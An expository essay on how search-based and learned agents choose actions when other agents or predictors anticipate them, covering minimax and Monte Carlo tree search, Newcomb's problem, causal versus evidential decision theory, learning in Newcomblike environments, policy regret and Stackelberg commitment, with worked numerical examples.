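# Planning by search when other agents anticipate the planner

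## Search, reactive policies and environments that anticipate the agent

In planning by search, a program simulates what would follow from each available action and takes the one whose simulated result scores best. Chess and Go programs play this way, and engineers use related methods for scheduling, vehicle routing and security patrols. The main alternative is to settle the behaviour beforehand, usually by training, so that the program computes its response directly. Either approach can do well when nobody else is trying to predict what the program will do. Often somebody is, such as a poker opponent or a driver who has learned that self-driving cars always give way. A plan can then fail because it is obvious, so the program has to consider how others will respond to the way it makes decisions.

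An *agent* is whatever chooses actions, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with, including other people and programs. The environment supplies an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, write each side as a function of the history so far: the agent maps a history to an action, and the environment maps a history ending in an action to the next observation and reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can meet. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent aims to maximize expected total reward, often with a discount on later rewards.

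This definition does not specify how the agent chooses its actions. A program that searches for ten seconds before each move has a policy just as a lookup table does, since anyone could run it from every position and record its moves. A predictor can therefore learn a searching agent's policy without knowing anything about the search.

### One step of search

Suppose the agent has two moves, A and B, and an opponent will then make one of two replies. The agent first generates its candidate actions, A and B. It simulates each one with a model of the environment, which gives four possible end positions. It then scores each position, either from the rules, if they settle the result (as with a win), or with an estimate of how promising the position looks. Say the positions after A score 9 and 2, and those after B score 5 and 4. Finally, the agent uses these scores to choose between A and B.

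The choice depends on what the agent assumes about the opponent. If the opponent replies at random, A is worth 5.5 on average and B 4.5. In *minimax* search, the agent assumes the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the agent, so A is worth 2, B is worth 4, and the agent plays B. Deeper minimax search takes the maximum at the agent's turns and the minimum at the opponent's. After acting, the agent can search again from the new position or keep following its old plan. *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) gives one procedure that replans before every action and another that replans only when necessary.

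Real games have far too many branches for this. A chess position offers about 35 moves and a Go position roughly 180, according to Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a survey of the method that lifted Go programs from average amateur to advanced amateur strength. Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one small piece at a time. Each iteration walks down the part of the tree already in memory (selection), adds a new position at the edge (expansion), plays the game out at random from there (simulation), and carries the result back up to every position on the path (backpropagation). To decide which branch to walk down, the most common version picks the action with the largest value of

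$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, $N(s)$ counts visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ counts tries of that action, and $C$ sets the appetite for exploration. Take a position with 100 visits, of which 80 went to a knight move averaging 0.6 and 20 to a pawn move averaging 0.5. With $C = \sqrt{2}$, the usual starting value, the knight move scores about 0.94 and the pawn move about 1.18. The next iteration tries the pawn move, despite its lower average, because the evidence on it is thin.

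The tree grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere. The agent can stop whenever its time runs out and play the action with the best average. In the example with moves A and B, A has the higher average in early iterations, when the opponent's replies are random. As its statistics improve, the simulated opponent settles on the reply that leaves the agent with 2, and A's average falls below B's.

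Newer systems replace the random playout with a neural network's estimate of the position. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such systems, lists an evaluation phase in place of the older method's simulation phase. In Leela Chess Zero, the chess engine studied in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the network also estimates in advance which moves are worth searching, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

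All of these methods assume that the next state of the environment follows from the current state and the action alone, an assumption Świechowski and colleagues include in the formal model. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write the general pattern as $\arg\max_a f(a)$, the action that maximises some function of the action, and observe that this presupposes that outcomes are a function of the action. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Emmy's world can contain copies of her and predictions of her, so there may be no well-defined $f$ for her to maximise. A search tree can contain other players, as minimax trees do, but they react to moves in the tree. The tree does not represent an opponent who acted earlier, based on a prediction of what this same search would return.

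### Acting without search

A *reactive policy* maps what the agent observes directly to an action, with no explicit search at the moment of choice. Such a policy can still be strong. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's move-proposing network on the Lichess server without tree search, it reached ratings between 2,099 and 2,306, depending on the time control. Much of this strength comes from training the network to match the share of visits that tree search gave each move in earlier games, so its choices reflect the results of many past searches.

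However, the boundary between searching and reacting is blurry. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) sorts trained agents into three groups. Explicit planners consult a simulator or a learned model of the environment when choosing actions. The paper's examples include MuZero, which runs Monte Carlo tree search inside a learned model. Implicit planners have no such model or planning algorithm, yet they behave as if they planned. The standard example is DRC, a recurrent network that performs better when it gets extra rounds of computation before acting. Non-planning agents, such as those trained with the algorithm IMPALA, also lack a model and a planning algorithm, and they do not behave as if they planned.

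Better play with more computation could have causes other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent. To count as planning, the agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal state where the agent would later push each box. These internal plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked. Altering the plans changed the agent's behaviour accordingly. I would put most weight on this last result, though it comes from one network in one single-player puzzle.

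Planning-like computation can also exist inside a network without determining the network's output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles that an intermediate layer of Leela's network solves but the final output gets wrong. Information about the winning continuation was still present in these cases and still had a causal effect, but later layers shifted towards safer moves. Steering the network away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. The evidence in language models is less consistent. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that a model about to write "accountant" can hold an internal representation of the word that makes it choose "an" over "a". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently, and even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead on rhyming couplets. Their circuit analysis stops at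 14 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

In practice, search and reactive policies differ in how they adapt when the other agents change. If a designer learns that an opponent has switched style, they can add the new style to the search's simulations, and the search can immediately choose a different action. A reactive policy must be retrained unless it can detect the change from its observations.

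### What the environment responds to

Usually, the environment responds only to the action taken. Sokoban boxes move when the player pushes them, whatever the player was thinking. A chess opponent who replies only to the board position also fits this case, which is why minimax works for chess.

In a *policy-dependent environment*, rewards or transitions depend on the agent's policy and not only on the actions it takes. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) models this by adding the policy $\pi$ to the inputs of the reward and transition functions, so the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$ is $R(s, a, s', \pi)$. ("Newcomblike" refers to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor fills boxes according to its forecast of the agent's choice.) The paper's example is an autonomous car that picks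 at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, while other drivers cannot tell which it picked. Careful days will probably look better, with fewer accidents and somewhat longer trips. If the manufacturer then makes every car careful, drivers learn that these cars yield and start cutting them off, so trips get much longer and some of the safety gain disappears. The experiment did not show this because it measured careful driving only under a fifty-fifty policy.

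The remaining possibility is that the environment has access to the agent's computation, by reading it or by running a copy. Such an environment can respond to what the agent *would* do in situations that never arise. Alexander and colleagues build a game in which a quarter of the rooms contain a button, and the agent's reward in those rooms is +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In the other rooms the agent's action has no effect; the environment simulates the agent to see whether it would push a button if there were one, and gives a reward of −1 if so and +1 if not. An agent that always pushes averages $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$ per turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. An agent that uses search in a room with a button compares +1 with −1, finds no later consequences of pushing, and pushes. Four standard learning algorithms also did poorly, averaging between −0.50 and −0.24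 per turn over 100,000 steps.

The same paper gives a starker example, in which two agents behave identically in every history they can reach, yet one receives a reward of 1 and the other 0. The reward depends on how the agent would respond to a history that neither agent can produce. Their responses to that history differ, but no record of past play would show this.

An observer can learn more about an agent's plans by reading its computation than by running it. Chung and colleagues trained predictors to forecast an agent's next five Sokoban moves, counting a forecast as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, a predictor that saw only the current state and action was right about 40% of the time. Adding the most-visited line in MuZero's search raised that to 87%. For DRC and IMPALA, adding the network's internal activations improved accuracy only moderately. An explicit search produces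 a plan that observers can interpret, while a network's hidden state is harder to decode. Similarly, someone who has the code of a randomized program can work out its action probabilities, and someone who also has the random seed can work out the action itself.

In the ordinary case, the reward for an action in a given situation doesn't depend on the policy that chose it. This is true of Sokoban but not of the careful car. Whether it is true can depend on what counts as the situation. Suppose an opponent adapts only to the moves it has seen. If the agent's description of the state includes the opponent's memory, the opponent is responding to actions in the ordinary way. Otherwise, the same move seems to change in value for no visible reason. To test whether the policy affects the reward, a designer has to change the policy for long enough that the other agents notice, so a daily coin flip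 like the one in the car example won't work.

*Anticipating environments* contain agents or predictors that respond to what they expect the agent to do. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give markets, users and institutions as examples. Some of these predictors have goals. A poker player predicts its opponents in order to win, and a designer who knows what the player wants can work out how it would respond to a policy it has never met. Other predictors have no goals, or none that explain their behaviour. The button game just applies a rule, and Bell and colleagues allow for drivers who irrationally cut in on a timid car. Game theory helps little in these cases because there are no payoffs from which to derive the response, so the designer has to learn it from data or guard against a range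 of possible responses.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game in which anticipation matters. The planner secretly chooses heads or tails, and the predictor guesses which. The planner loses 1 if the guess is correct and wins 1 if it is wrong.

Suppose the planner has seen the predictor guess heads in 40% of past rounds. Its search values heads at $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$ and tails at $-0.2$, so it plays heads. Heads is the *best response* to a predictor that guesses heads 40% of the time, meaning the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. But a predictor that can reproduce this calculation will guess heads and win. The planner could foresee that and switch to tails, and the predictor could foresee the switch. Extra layers of reasoning change the planner's choice but don't make it harder to predict, as long as the predictor can follow them.

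If the predictor is right with probability $q$, a deterministic planner earns

$$(1-q)(+1) + q(-1) = 1 - 2q$$

per round. That is −0.2 at 60% accuracy, −0.8 at 90%, and −1 against a perfect predictor. A fair coin earns 0 on average whatever the predictor does, provided the predictor cannot foresee the coin. Flipping it is a *mixed strategy*, one that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities.

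More generally, suppose the planner plays heads with probability $h$ and the predictor guesses heads with probability $g$. The planner's expected payoff is $(2h-1)(1-2g)$, which is zero for every $g$ when $h = \tfrac12$ and zero for every $h$ when $g = \tfrac12$. So when both choose heads half the time, neither can gain by changing alone. This pair of strategies is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others.

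When $h$ is not one half, a predictor that knows $h$ guesses the likelier side every time and wins $|2h-1|$ per round on average. This is the planner's *exploitability*, which is how much a strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, to an opponent that best-responds to it. A planner that plays heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 0.2, and one that always plays heads has an exploitability of 1. Results against a particular opponent may not reveal any of this exploitability. For example, always playing heads breaks even on average against a predictor that guesses by coin flip, just as flipping a fair coin does.

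Playing the equilibrium strategy is safe, but it forgoes winnings against a predictable opponent. Against someone who guesses heads every time, always playing tails earns 1 per round, while flipping a fair coin earns nothing on average. But a planner that always plays tails will lose every round if its opponent notices and starts guessing tails. How much to risk on an opponent's current habits depends on a judgement about that opponent, which the equilibrium does not provide.

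The case for randomising does not depend on the predictor wanting to win. Bell and colleagues formalise an old puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which a man must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the man will choose. Survival is worth 10. If the man stays in Damascus with probability $p$, and Death's destination follows the same probabilities, the man's expected payoff is $20p(1-p)$, whatever Death's goal. This is 0 if he is certain to choose one city and 5 if he is equally likely to choose either.

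Randomising can be a mistake when the other agent is a partner. In a coordination game from the same paper, both players get 2 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if they differ. Two players who each flip a coin average 0.75 each. Two who reliably choose the first option get 2 each, so both benefit from being predictable.

### The order of a designer's decisions

The designer of an agent first has to decide what the agent should choose over. If an action yields the same reward under every policy, the agent can compare single actions. Otherwise it has to compare whole policies, and it may have to commit to one before others forecast its behavior. The designer then has to decide how to model the other agents, which might be treated as part of the environment, as opponents who pick the worst reply for the agent, as best responders with goals of their own, or as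 patterns learned from data. It is better to decide whether to search at all after making these choices, because a search inherits every error in the model it simulates with, and training against opponents who adapt can produce a reactive policy that already mixes its actions sensibly.

Many strong systems combine search with a trained policy, so the designer must also decide how far search during play may depart from that policy. Whether the agent should reveal its next move depends on who is watching, so it should hide the move in matching pennies but announce it in a coordination game. A good average score against a fixed set of opponents is weak evidence of a strong agent, because a matching-pennies player that always chooses heads can have one too. The test has to include an opponent that studies the finished agent and adapts to it.

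## Choosing one action at a time against a predictor

A search over single actions varies the action and holds everything else constant, including any forecast someone has already made of the agent's choice. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether this is a mistake. The argument began with *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969), which presented a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb.

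### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The predictor is usually right, and the agent knows all this.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
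|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whether or not the opaque box contains the million, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. A planner that assumes what the opaque box contains, simulates both actions with those contents and compares the results will therefore take both boxes, regardless of how many simulations it runs or how likely it thinks the million is.

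The comparison changes when payoffs are averaged over many agents. Suppose the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$ whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxers then average $\alpha \times \$1{,}000{,}000$, and two-boxers average $(1-\alpha) \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + \$1{,}000$. At 90% accuracy, that is $900,000 against $101,000. The averages are equal when $2\alpha = 1.001$, or $\alpha = 0.5005$, so one-boxers come out ahead even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The threshold is this low because the opaque prize is a thousand times the visible one. If the opaque prize were $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time for one-boxers to come out ahead.

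### The causal and the evidential rule

The two ways of doing the sum correspond to two rules of choice. *Evidential decision theory* weights each state of the world $s$ by its probability given that the agent takes action $a$:

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, u(a, s)$$

Here $u(a,s)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Choosing one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so one-boxing is the better choice under the evidential rule whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5005.

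*Causal decision theory* takes the states to be whatever the agent's action cannot influence, and gives them the same probabilities for every action:

$$U(a) = \sum_s P(s)\, u(a, s)$$

If $p$ is the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$, so the causal rule recommends two-boxing for every $p$.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the causal rule as a procedure. The agent draws a graph of what causes what, cuts every arrow leading into its own action, sets the action and works out what follows. They add that many AI systems use this rule implicitly. A tree search does the same when it samples a hidden state and tries each action against that sample, since both methods remove the link between the action and whatever the predictor saw.

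Causal decision theory is the prevailing view among philosophers who distinguish it from evidential decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Its appeal is that a good decision should bring about good outcomes, and an action can be a sign of a good outcome without helping to cause it.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which an evidential agent loses money by paying for good news. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the program perfectly, may ask it for $100 million. She asks only if there is no scandal and she predicts that the program will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. Once she has asked, paying is proof that there is no scandal and refusing is proof that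 there is one, so an evidential agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays. On average, a program that would pay loses about $100.2 million, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. A causal agent refuses, since paying cannot undo a scandal.

Copies of a program can create the same conflict as Newcomb's problem, so the problem matters to designers even though it can look artificial. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $2p$ and defecting $2p+1$, so a player following the causal rule defects. But if the two players choose alike 90% of the time, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 1.2.

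### The two-box offer

A causal planner in Newcomb's problem still gains money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which it voluntarily makes a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both parties know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

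Whichever box the buyer takes, it holds $3 with probability 0.25. Its contents are worth $0.75 on average, so the buyer loses an average of $0.25. Declining costs nothing, so a buyer who follows the evidential rule declines.

The causal planner cannot change yesterday's prediction, so it asks how likely each box is to hold money, whatever it does now. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities it gives to the seller having predicted a purchase of box 1 and of box 2, and $p_0$ the probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 holds money with probability $p_0 + p_2$ and box 2 with probability $p_0 + p_1$. These two numbers add up to

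$$2p_0 + p_1 + p_2 = 1 + p_0 \ge 1,$$

so at least one of them is a half or more. That box has expected contents of at least $1.50, and buying it appears to earn at least $0.50. The planner buys.

The inequality holds for every choice of probabilities, so the result does not depend on a careless one. The calculation leaves out the relevant figure of 25%, which is the chance that a box contains money *given* that the buyer takes it, because the causal rule does not condition on the buyer's action. After paying, the planner can condition on its purchase as it would on any other fact. It then agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and would prefer to have taken the other one.

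The same thing happens if the seller returns the next day with new boxes, even if the buyer can look inside both boxes after every sale. At least one box holds money each day, so over a long record at least one of the two has held money at least half the time. A planner that takes its probabilities from that record will buy again.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after the prediction has been made, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit to declining on Tuesday, so it predicts that it will buy, expects to lose $0.25 by doing so, and pays the $0.20. Turning down both offers would have cost nothing. A buyer who used the evidential rule on Monday would also pay if it knew it would use the causal rule on Tuesday, so the fault lies in Tuesday's purchase.

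The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy. If she is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, she profits by putting any amount between 2 and $2/(1-2\varepsilon)$ dollars in the boxes. At 60% accuracy, that range is 2 to 2.50 dollars. People are often this predictable: Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors bot that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds. The seller can predict a deterministic program perfectly if she has read its code.

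### How causal theorists reply

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. David Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had the chance to take the million, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a dinner where the host serves a five-star menu to people who endorse causal decision theory and offers evidential theorists rotten meat or stale bread. The meals are no evidence about which theory is right, because the guests had different options. Comparing earnings can also favour either side. In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a sequence of choices in which the evidential rule predictably does worse.

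This reply works less well for the two-box offer, because every buyer there can keep its money by declining, and the causal planner gives up that option. The reply is also of limited use to a designer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can accept that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, while still holding that the act of one-boxing is irrational. A designer who writes the program before anyone predicts it is in this position, and can give the program the disposition that earns more.

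Other replies modify the causal rule. Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should make only *ratifiable* choices, meaning choices that still look best once the agent takes into account that it has made them. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so an agent who follows this requirement still misses out on the million. In the two-box offer no choice is ratifiable, because a buyer who settles on either box should expect the money to be in the other, and one who decides to decline should expect money in both.

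The buyer could do better by tossing an unpredictable coin to pick a box. That box holds $3 at least half the time, so the purchase earns at least $0.50 on average and is ratifiable. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond with a seller who leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a coin toss. The buyer would then rather buy nothing if it knows it will toss the coin, but would rather buy if it knows it will buy nothing. Another problem is that the unmodified causal rule never strictly prefers tossing the coin, so it permits an agent that always breaks ties predictably.

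Another proposal lets deliberation change the agent's beliefs. Joyce (2012) argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that alleged counterexamples to the theory force agents to choose before they have used all their information about the consequences of their acts. In models of deliberation that Brian Skyrms developed, the agent starts with a probability for each of its own options, works out which looks best, raises the probability of that option, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing. If the buyer in the two-box offer leans towards box 1, that box looks more likely to be empty, so the buyer shifts back towards box 2. The process settles when the buyer is equally likely to choose either box.

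Deliberation leaves the buyer indifferent between the boxes, but each box still seems to have a 50% chance of holding $3, so buying looks $0.50 better than declining. If the seller can predict the final pick 75% of the time, the buyer still loses $0.25 on average.

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger uses similar models to argue that an agent who reflects on its own beliefs and desires can break the correlation between its act and the prediction. The evidential rule would then recommend two-boxing, as the causal rule does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the two rules can still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. A program is in this position when it faces someone who has studied its code.

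Schwarz uses a variant of Death in Damascus to raise another difficulty. In this version, Death predicts the man's destination with only 60% accuracy, and Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up undecided. He should surely just pick a city, although neither choice is ratifiable. A designer needs a rule that returns an action in cases like this too.

The most promising repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss gives the buyer a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Under one distribution box 1 is probably empty, and under another box 2 is. If the buyer judges each option by its worst case, both purchases look like losses and it declines. It still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution. Infra-Bayesian agents also plan for the worst case over a set of possibilities. Functional and updateless decision theory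 depart further from the causal rule by prescribing what the agent's whole decision procedure should do.

### Whether learning repairs the fault

A learning agent can come to decline the seller's offer without a theory of predictors. If the seller repeats her offer to a program that averages the past payoffs of each option, the average is about −$0.25 for buying and $0 for declining, so the program stops buying. These averages are conditional on the program's own actions, as the evidential rule requires.

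This works if the seller predicts each individual action with fixed accuracy, including the occasional experimental purchase. Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which rewards depend only on the state and the action, if it has such a predictor and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. They study the harder case, in which the predictor knows the agent's action probabilities but not which action the agent will draw, as would someone who has the program's code but not its random seed.

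Their model, the *Newcomblike decision process*, is a Markov decision process with the policy $\pi$ added to the inputs of its transition and reward functions. In a one-state version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 otherwise, and two-boxing pays 15 or 5. On average one-boxing pays $10p$ and two-boxing $10p+5$, so the policy as a whole earns

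$$p(10p) + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p.$$

The best policy is always to one-box, for 10 per round. Yet at every value of $p$, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from each action in each state and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. With one state and no future to consider, the update after receiving reward $r$ is

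$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(a) + \eta\, r,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A learner that one-boxes 95% of the time sees one-boxing pay 9.5 on average, and its experiments with two-boxing pay 14.5. It therefore two-boxes more often, which lowers the payoff of both actions but leaves the gap at 5. If it converges, it ends up two-boxing and earning 5. The fifty-fifty experiment with careful and aggressive self-driving cars misleads the manufacturer in the same way.

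The general theorem assumes that the probability of taking a highest-valued action tends to 1, and that if the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values under that policy. Then any policy the learner converges to is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting, meaning it takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent is following it. This is because if some other action were better under the final policy, accurate estimates would eventually show it, and the learner would stop following that policy.

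Every Newcomblike process in which rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but that policy may not be good. In the coordination game from the previous section, with a partner who draws from the same policy, always choosing the option worth 1 is ratifiable even though another option is worth 2. A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that the actions it still takes are equally good. It could keep one-boxing, but only because it stopped testing two-boxing.

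Some learners never settle on any policy. In Death in Damascus, where choosing one city with probability $p$ earns $20p(1-p)$ on average, the only ratifiable policy is an even mix. An *ε-greedy* learner takes its top-rated action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise experiments, so it cannot converge to an even mix. It can switch back and forth and perhaps visit each city half the time overall, but its choice on any given day is almost certain, and Death can see which city it favours. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the learner earns $20 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 0.2 per day, whereas flipping a fair coin would earn 5.

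*Softmax* learners do better here. They choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, and a "temperature" controls how random the choice is. Bell and colleagues ran one on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which the best policy, also the only ratifiable one, goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy if its temperature fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem in which learning pushes a learner away from the only ratifiable policy when it gets close. They proved that in this problem a broad class of learners, including softmax with falling temperature, almost surely does not converge to that policy.

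A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss, against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities. Always playing rock draws every round and earns 0. Playing each move with equal probability, which is ratifiable, earns −3 on average. In simulations, ε-greedy learners cycled among the three moves in ever longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither ε-greedy nor slow-cooling softmax learners converge in this game, but they have no proof.

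These results cover value-based learners without a model of the environment, and the paper leaves policy-gradient and model-based methods for later work. It mentions that a learner could in principle avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies instead of actions. In the Newcomb example, such a learner would compare values of $5 + 5p$ and find that one-boxing more often increases the value.

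### Regret when the adversary reacts

A designer might hope to catch these failures by measuring how much better the agent could have done. The usual measure in online learning, *regret*, can miss them. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the loss in round $t$ depend on every action so far, $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$. The player sees only the loss it actually suffers. Ordinary regret compares the player's total loss over $T$ rounds with that of the best single action $y$:

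$$\max_y\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},\,y)\right]$$

In the second term, the adversary is still reacting to the player's real past actions while the player secretly plays $y$. Nobody could ever be in that situation. *Policy regret* lets the adversary react to the alternative as well:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

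Ordinary regret and policy regret are equal if the adversary ignores the agent's past actions. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose Newcomb's problem is repeated 1,000 times with a crude predictor that fills the opaque box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round, and the box starts full. An agent that always two-boxes gets $1,001,000 in the first round and $1,000 in each of the other 999, for a total of $2 million. Its ordinary regret is measured against one-boxing with the same, mostly empty boxes, which would have earned only $1 million, so its regret is zero. Its policy regret is $998 million, because the box would have been full every round if the agent had always one-boxed, and it would have earned $1 billion.

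Policy regret and ordinary regret can also rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that always one-boxes has no policy regret in this game, but its ordinary regret is $1 million, because taking both boxes with the predictions unchanged would have added $1,000 in every round. Training the agent to minimise ordinary regret would teach it to stop one-boxing, even though one-boxing earns it $1 billion.

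No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that responds only to the player's first action. If the player starts with a particular action $y$, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing in any round. A player that starts with $y$ half the time loses about $T/2$ on average over $T$ rounds, while always playing a different action would have lost nothing. Its ordinary regret is zero because its later actions don't change the loss.

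They also describe an adversary that simulates the learner. EXP3, a standard algorithm for this setting, keeps a probability for each action. The adversary runs the same calculation and sets the loss of each action equal to its probability. These losses push EXP3 towards choosing uniformly, and it keeps losing at a constant rate, whereas repeating any single action would bring the average loss per round towards zero.

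A learner can do better if the adversary's memory is limited. An adversary has *memory* $m$ if its losses depend only on the current action and the previous $m$. The crude Newcomb predictor has memory 1, as does an adversary that imposes a fixed penalty for switching actions. Arora and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm to such adversaries by making it repeat each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds and learn only from the batch's average loss. In the repeated Newcomb game with batches of 50, a one-boxing batch that follows a two-boxing batch averages $980,000 per round, because the opaque box is empty only in the first round. A two-boxing batch that follows a one-boxing batch averages $21,000. The learner comes to favor one-boxing because the batch averages reflect what each action earns when repeated.

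If the original algorithm has ordinary regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, and $\tau$ is greater than $m$, the batched version has policy regret of at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term grows with the batch size because longer batches leave fewer chances to learn. The second shrinks as batches get longer because the adversary is still reacting to the previous batch in only the first $m$ rounds of each new one. The last covers an unfinished batch at the end. For EXP3, whose ordinary regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the best batch size grows as $T^{1/3}$ and policy regret as $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, memory 1, losses between 0 and 1, a million rounds and batches of 47, the leading term of the bound is about 0.04 per round. The algorithm does not require $m$ as an input, although the bound grows in proportion to $m+1$.

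A planner can have low policy regret and still play badly if it is compared only with single actions repeated forever. In matching pennies, a predictor that always guesses the planner's last move has memory 1 and beats any constant choice from the second round on. A planner that always plays heads therefore loses almost every round, yet has essentially no policy regret. Alternating between heads and tails would win almost every round. Arora and colleagues extend their guarantee to alternatives that switch actions a fixed number of times, but this doesn't cover alternation, which switches every round.

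## Fixing a policy in advance and deciding when to stop thinking

An agent could search once over whole policies instead of comparing single actions while taking others' predictions as given. It would score each policy by what happens when others anticipate it, then follow the highest-scoring one. In matching pennies, this search selects the policy of choosing by a fair coin flip.

Game theorists call the player who fixes a policy first the *leader* and the player who responds to it the *follower*. Such games are called Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed them in 1934.

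### What commitment is worth

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a standard example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Up earns the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader instead binds itself to Down and the follower sees this before moving, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. Just announcing Down would not work, because the leader would still gain 1 by switching to Up, and the follower would expect it to.

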